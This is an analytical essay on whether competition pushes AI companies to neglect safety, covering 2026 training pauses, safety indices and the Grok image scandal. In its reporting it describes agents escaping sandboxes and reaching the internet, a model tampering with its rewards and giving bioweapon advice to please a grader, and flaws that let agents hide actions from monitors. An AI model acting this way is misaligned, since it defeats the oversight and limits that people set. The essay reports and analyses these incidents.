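In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). These environments are the tasks and scoring systems on which a model practises. During the pause, Anthropic built a detector to catch models that try to escape. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still awaiting human review. Anthropic did not say what share of its training had stopped, so it is hard to estimate how much the pause slowed the company down.

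The company had taken a similar step in April, before any of the summer's incidents, when it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. Its staff had been producing environments faster than they could check them, and models had learned to cheat on some. Some training runs had also accidentally used a model's private reasoning, which may teach it to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, staff flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments and restored those only after fixing them. The freeze stopped changes to the training material, but not necessarily training itself.

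An experiment suggests that such checks matter for safety. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In cybersecurity simulations, the model broke out of its *sandbox* (an isolated computing environment), attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. It would also give advice on building bioweapons if that would satisfy a grader. Neither the original model nor several public Claude models behaved as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to fix the environments, because a model that learns to cheat on its tasks is a worse product.

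That spring, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic dates most of this work to before July, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described the transfers together with the summer pauses, which makes them look like a reaction to the incidents.

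Anthropic acted in the spring, before the public anger that followed the incidents, so it could not have been responding to that anger. It gave up new features, which customers notice, to protect its systems. Its motives were still mixed, because one of its main worries was that well-resourced attackers would try to steal Mythos, and a stolen model would hurt the company's business as well as public safety.

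### OpenAI stops again in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to search an offline copy of the web found a gap in the company's filters and reached the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and retested its defences, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. It also said it would not resume training the model. Abandoning a model is a larger sacrifice than a short delay, but OpenAI did not disclose how much work had gone into this one.

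The pause ended on 1 October, but the public learned this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That figure counts from the day of the incident, but the company decided on the wider pause later and announced it on 25 September, so most of the affected work may have stopped for as little as six days.

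OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training. But on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported more weaknesses, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

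Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) quotes Von Arx, the Nightingale founder, who asked when the pause was announced whether OpenAI would find the root cause or just patch the problem and restart as soon as possible. Her worry was reasonable, because OpenAI's earlier fix had not held. In August, the company had said that its new network controls would prevent a single compromised system from giving an agent unauthorised access to the internet. A month later, an agent got that access through a single gap in a filter.

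With hindsight, OpenAI restarted training too early in August, or at least with weaker protection than it thought it had. Fear of falling behind may have made it hurry, but engineers also miss flaws when they aren't rushed. The company expects to "hit pause" again as further problems emerge, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), so it evidently thinks it can survive more than one short pause.

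### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic's autumn delay is the most interesting of the pauses because it did not follow an accident. Amodei wrote in a November essay that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

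The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during this period, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. It also postponed full internal use of another frontier model, which is rarer than withholding a model from customers. Scripps News adds that Anthropic was setting up new computing systems to protect its model weights from theft.

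Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are so close together and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. If Anthropic led its closest American rival by three months, the delay would use up almost half of that lead, but only about an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. By Amodei's figures, then, competition from OpenAI and Google limits how long Anthropic can wait much more than competition from China does.

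The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for capability research probably slows the company much less. Researchers can keep using the previous model, so they lose only the extra work the new one would have let them do. They would lose just under three days' work if the new model made them 20% more productive, and 14 days' work if it doubled their productivity. The wait is therefore a mild restraint for now, but it would slow the company more in the situation that Amodei fears most, when each model is much better at building the next.

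### Did rivals wait, or gain?

No rival announced a training pause to match one of these steps. OpenAI and Anthropic both had some reinforcement learning on hold in August, but each was dealing with its own incidents.

However, one company's disclosure made another more careful. Anthropic began its July investigation after OpenAI reported that its models had escaped a sandbox, and it found three incidents involving Claude that it might otherwise have learned of much later. Rivals can evidently warn each other of dangers as well as push each other to move faster, and they can give these warnings without agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

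Google kept releasing Gemini 4 models in the autumn, including Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. It did not wait for Anthropic, which would have been starting to pretrain its next model that month. But Google must have trained Neon well before its release, so the launch isn't evidence that Google sped up to exploit Anthropic's delay.

For the same reason, products kept arriving while training was on hold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came out of the company's biggest training run yet, on more than 100,000 processors. The paused run was for later versions. A developer can keep selling the models it has already trained for months after it stops training new ones, which is why sceptics are right that customers hardly noticed the pauses.

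This lag between training and sales is the main reason a few weeks of data can't show what a developer lost by pausing. Suppose Anthropic needs five months from the start of pretraining to a launch. A model due to begin training in mid-November would go on sale in mid-April, or at the end of May if a pause delayed it by six weeks. Until April, Anthropic would be selling the same models either way, so its revenue, usage and benchmark scores in November and December would reflect earlier decisions. If customers moved to Google in the spring, the pause could be the reason, but so could lower prices, a better model or a larger supply of chips.

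Share prices react faster, because investors try to anticipate future profits. Anthropic's shares jumped on the day of Amodei's essay, but it is hard to attribute that gain to the essay because the price had been volatile since the shares' debut on 19 November. Reuters reports that the shares had dipped below their offer price of $83 the week before the essay, then recovered to $91.88 before the jump. According to Scripps News, the company's value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and then settled at around $1.3 trillion.

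Anthropic's share prospectus warned that safety measures could slow the company down relative to competitors. Investors still bought $81 billion of shares in what WPXI calls the largest initial public offering on record, so they were evidently willing to own a company that said it might fall behind for the sake of safety. However, many of them may have regarded the warning as routine, and it doesn't show how much a delay would hurt the company.

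### Was the November delay real?

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so one commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on the later stages of their training anyway. This doubt is serious because developers have limited computing power, so gaps between large pretraining runs are normal, and a developer could call one a safety measure without changing its plans.

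Another commenter replied that a fake delay would be so blatant that an employee would expose it. This has some support, since staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI did talk to reporters that autumn about their safety worries. But employees of a newly listed company often own its shares, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. Legal risk may be the stronger safeguard, because investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important, and Anthropic had been public for 11 days when Amodei described the delay.

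METR may be able to settle the question. It works inside the company and has already estimated how fast models improve, which should be harder to establish than the schedule for a pretraining run. Until someone outside the company confirms the November date, a delay seems likely, but it is uncertain whether it lasted six weeks.

RogerDearnaley, a third commenter, pointed to other sacrifices, above all the transfer of researchers from capabilities to safety. Anthropic would find this harder to fake than a change of date, because the researchers know what they are working on. But a company gives up little by moving pretraining staff when there is no pretraining to do. The transfers in the spring, when product teams dropped most new features, are better evidence that Anthropic was willing to give something up. OpenAI's use of extra computing power for monitoring is a comparable sacrifice, and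 Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also reported that the company shifted resources towards safety that summer.

### Were the companies just avoiding lawsuits?

Four of the six pauses followed a security incident, and even a company with no competitors would probably have paused in those cases. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers has good legal reasons to stop, even if its leaders don't care about safety. California later sued OpenAI over such incidents.

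This explanation makes the pauses weaker evidence of good intentions, but it does little to defend the strong thesis. Whatever its motive, OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice in three months while rivals kept releasing models. Between the pauses, it launched a model that its president called a "generational leap". If competition had left OpenAI no choice, the threat of a lawsuit should not have been enough to stop it.

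A harder objection is that the pauses were too short to test the thesis. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days at most, which a company can make up by working faster afterwards. RogerDearnaley thinks Anthropic was able to accept its delay partly because OpenAI had lost about as much time to safety problems that autumn. OpenAI's announced pause was much shorter than six weeks, but it had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so he may be right that Anthropic was falling behind less than it seemed.

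His defence of Anthropic also helps explain why even a sincere developer might keep its pauses short. Suppose a company thinks powerful AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the company gets there first, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. If it has an even chance of being first, the probability of a good outcome is 70%. Now suppose a pause would raise the 80% to 82%. The pause is worthwhile only if the company still has at least about a 45% chance of being first. So a developer that trusts itself much more than its rivals will end a pause sooner than it would like, even if it doesn't care about money.

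Those numbers are invented, and companies tend to overrate how careful they are. But this kind of race pressure doesn't depend on greed, and only evidence that rivals are careful or will also wait would relieve it. January will be a better test. If Anthropic finds that its security still falls short and a rival is about to launch a stronger model, it will give up far more by extending the delay than it did by announcing it.

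## Why do companies under the same competition behave differently?

If competition dictated how AI companies behave, those that sell similar products to the same customers should be about equally careful. Large differences between them are therefore evidence against the strong thesis, but only if the companies are in similar positions. A company that is behind may feel more pressure than the leader, so the strong thesis can explain why a leader is careful and a laggard is not, but it can't easily explain why two laggards behave differently.

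### How the companies score

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies in July. The Institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, harm already done and governance. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the Institute averaged their grades.

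*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for evidence that the 16 signatories had met them in what those companies had published by the end of 2024.

| Company | Overall grade, 2026 index (score) | Harm already done | Governance | White House indicators met |
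|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | 80% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | C | 83% |
| Google | C (2.01) | C | C- | 77% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | D+ | 67% |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F | Did not sign |

The Institute can't verify what companies report about themselves, and it is not a neutral observer. Its index counts whether a company answered the Institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, a prohibition the Institute campaigns for. The French developer Mistral, which came last, objected that the framework does not suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The evidence also ends on 3 June, so OpenAI's grade does not reflect the Hugging Face attack or the pauses that followed.

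Wang and colleagues gave a zero wherever they found no public evidence, so a company that had good security but kept it secret scored no better than one with none. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI scored one indicator higher than Anthropic and two higher than Google. Some points were easy to earn. Meta got one for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

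Small gaps in these scores therefore mean little, but the gap between Meta and xAI is more informative because the two companies moved in opposite directions under similar competition. Both were trying to catch up with the three leaders, and both have a dominant founder and ties to a social network. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The grades changed less than the ranks, from D to D+ for Meta and from D to F for xAI. xAI also did not answer the questionnaire, for the first time since the first edition, which may account for some of its fall.

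The companies did move together on some matters. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as the erosion of a voluntary system before governments had a durable replacement. Between 2024 and 2026, all four also reversed earlier bans on military use. The weak thesis would predict this, since competition can push every company towards less caution and still leave some far more cautious than others. But these changes could also reflect the companies' shared government, which wanted military AI and showed little interest in regulation.

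### Grok and the images

xAI had a safety framework by 2026, but the index's reviewers found nothing in it that linked a dangerous test result to a decision about release. They saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The company had also launched Grok 4 without a system card.

The most serious failure involved a much simpler danger than the ones safety frameworks cover. In late 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, found they could tag Grok under someone's photograph and ask it to undress the person. In many cases it complied and posted the result publicly. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week of 25 December. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of these, 81% showed people presenting as women and 2% showed people who appeared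 to be 18 or younger, as judged by Google's Gemini model.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample.

xAI's own rules already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. When the BBC asked for comment, the company sent an automatic reply that read "legacy media lies", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Rabbit Hole*. Musk warned that users who asked for illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. The platform then limited the image tool to paying subscribers. PetaPixel's *UK Regulators Open Investigation into X’s Grok Amid Nudify Scandal* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for the British prime minister, who called this "insulting" to victims because it turned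 the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok altogether. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found explicit AI-generated images on Grok.

Competition may have given xAI a reason to offer a more permissive product than its rivals, but the company still had a choice. xAI kept selling its image feature, whereas Google, while trying to catch up with ChatGPT in 2024, turned off AI images of people for months over a far less serious fault.

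### Five possible explanations

Founders' beliefs explain some of the contrast. In February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract, while xAI committed itself to military work "without ideological constraints", as the index reports. But a founder's fear of AI does not reliably predict his company's safeguards. Musk signed the 2023 pause letter and supported SB 1047, but his dislike of restrictions on speech is probably a better guide to Grok's safeguards. Despite Anthropic's principles, the index's reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system.

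*Ownership and board structure* seem to fit the table well, because the governance grades rank the companies in the same order as the overall grades. A trust helps oversee Anthropic, whereas Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases. However, founders choose these structures, so a strong board may reflect a cautious founder. A board's formal power can also prove weak. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

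The type of customer could matter because a bank buying AI asks for more paperwork than a consumer using a chatbot. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models, which is not the same as safety. The three highest scorers, led by IBM with 95 out of 100, all sell mainly to businesses, and xAI tied for last with 14. But Anthropic, which also earns most of its money from businesses, scored in the middle with Google, OpenAI and Meta.

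Legal risk should have made xAI careful. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its global revenue, and a court could block X in the country. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026. Many of the same laws apply to xAI's rivals, so the companies must behave differently partly because some take the threat more seriously than others. Meta received a D- for harm already done, despite a jury finding of $375 million over children's safety, which suggests that even a large penalty doesn't guarantee good conduct.

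*Position in the race* fits the broad ranking, since the three leaders score best. It also fits Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, which found weak evidence that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often. But leaders also have more money for safety staff and more dangerous models to test, which would raise their scores even if they felt the same pressure as other companies.

Five companies are too few to test five explanations separately. Judging by Meta and xAI, though, position in the race, a dominant founder and a consumer business can't fully explain the differences. The reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to advanced risks changed after it reshuffled its leadership, which suggests that the people in charge matter a good deal.

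### Can competition reward safety?

Amodei believes that companies can compete to be more responsible, for example when recruiting. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice. When they accept, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

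This is plausible in an industry where companies compete for a few researchers, but it rests on Amodei's word. Mowshowitz also points out that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has reason to praise its practices, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about those practices.

Safety frameworks offer better evidence, because outsiders can follow how they spread. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's example in writing one, and governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 then secured promises from other developers, including xAI, to write frameworks inspired by those three. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty signatories had not kept that promise. The practice had therefore spread from one company to twelve, but governments were responsible for much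 of that spread.

The copies were often poor. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, measured the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Rivals could thus have tripled the median score by copying one another and had not done so. (Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies promise, which may differ from what they do.)

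One reason may be that the major developers want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a very high one, as Wan and colleagues suggest. If so, competition encourages a company to be no worse than its peers, which is a weaker incentive than a race to the top. The Future of Life Institute (2026) hopes its index will create reputational pressure to counterbalance the pressure for profit. That may work on companies that care about their reputation for safety, but xAI's response to the Grok scandal suggests it cared less than most.

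Companies can also follow one another in weakening safety commitments. One of the index's reviewers thought Anthropic's rewrite of its pause pledge had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But OpenAI had added its competitor clause ten months earlier, so the timing doesn't support blaming Anthropic alone.

### Waymo and Cruise

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a more general argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

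1. Races to the bottom on safety have been common in industries such as meatpacking, mining and steamboats.
2. They happen when companies can leave others to bear the cost of accidents.
3. Regulation can make companies bear that cost themselves, and the race then ends.
4. **Conclusion:** AI companies need not race to the bottom if governments apply familiar kinds of regulation.

Their example from AI is the self-driving car. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, which carelessness had helped to ruin, in December 2024. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company and had a better safety record, kept expanding, and its caution did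 not prevent it from winning in this market.

The comparison supports their claim that competition and safety can go together, but it involves only two companies, and Waymo also had a rich owner and years more experience. The comparison also depends on features that chatbots lack. A robotaxi company needs a permit that the state can withdraw, and everyone can see whose car caused an injury. xAI needed no such permit to launch Grok. Eleven months after the scandal, Vergnolle still regarded the European Commission's investigation as a test of whether regulators could enforce the existing rules.

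Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for frequent, visible harms than for rare catastrophes. Cruise's accident injured one person, and regulators could act before more people were hurt. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, the developer might be ruined too, but too late to protect anybody.

### Does a careful company speed up the others?

Amodei admits that a race to the top works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but says the effect is weaker.

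If Anthropic's example reduced the whole industry's risk by a fifth, and the faster pace then raised it by a quarter, the two effects would cancel out (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Nobody has measured either effect. But if a rumour about Anthropic's unreleased chatbot did hurry the launch of ChatGPT, a careful company can speed up a rival without releasing anything.

### Do the careless companies win?

A defender of the strong thesis can accept that companies differ but deny that the differences matter. On this view, caution slows a company's growth, faster-growing companies attract the money, chips and staff, and the careless ones end up determining how fast the industry moves. Competition would then select for careless companies even if it never forced a careful one to change.

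Selection against cautious companies would be fast only if caution greatly slowed their growth. If two companies start out the same size and the cautious one's growth factor is 10% smaller than its rival's each year, it will still be 73% as large as its rival after three years. If its growth factor is half its rival's, it will be only 12.5% as large.

Anthropic, the most careful company, has so far not lost the competition. At the end of 2023, its annualised revenue was about $100 million, roughly a twentieth of OpenAI's. By 2025, Wan and colleagues called it one of the fastest-growing technology companies in history, and by 2026 its models had caught up with OpenAI's. The companies with failing safety grades did not take the lead. DeepSeek, for example, did not have a top-ten model when the Future of Life Institute chose companies for its index in April 2026.

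This record is evidence against the claim that caution ruins a company, but it doesn't show that caution helps one succeed. Anthropic may owe its success to its coding tools, its business customers or the quality of its researchers, and it might have grown even faster with weaker safeguards. Anthropic is also careful only compared with its rivals, since its overall grade is a C+.

Competition could also select among practices instead of companies. Anthropic prospered, but it gave up its pledge to pause. If a company can stay near the front only by dropping its most burdensome commitments, the same careful company will remain in the market with fewer safeguards. This version of the selection argument fits the record best, but it is incomplete, because Anthropic kept other burdensome safeguards and delayed Mythos and its next training run after it had changed the pledge.

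A careless company can also influence the pace without winning, as DeepSeek did with R1. Some harm depends on the least careful developer, however careful the others are. Anthropic's safeguards did not protect the people whose photographs Grok altered. That is a good reason for rules that bind every company, but it does not show that xAI had no choice, since xAI's own policy already banned the images.
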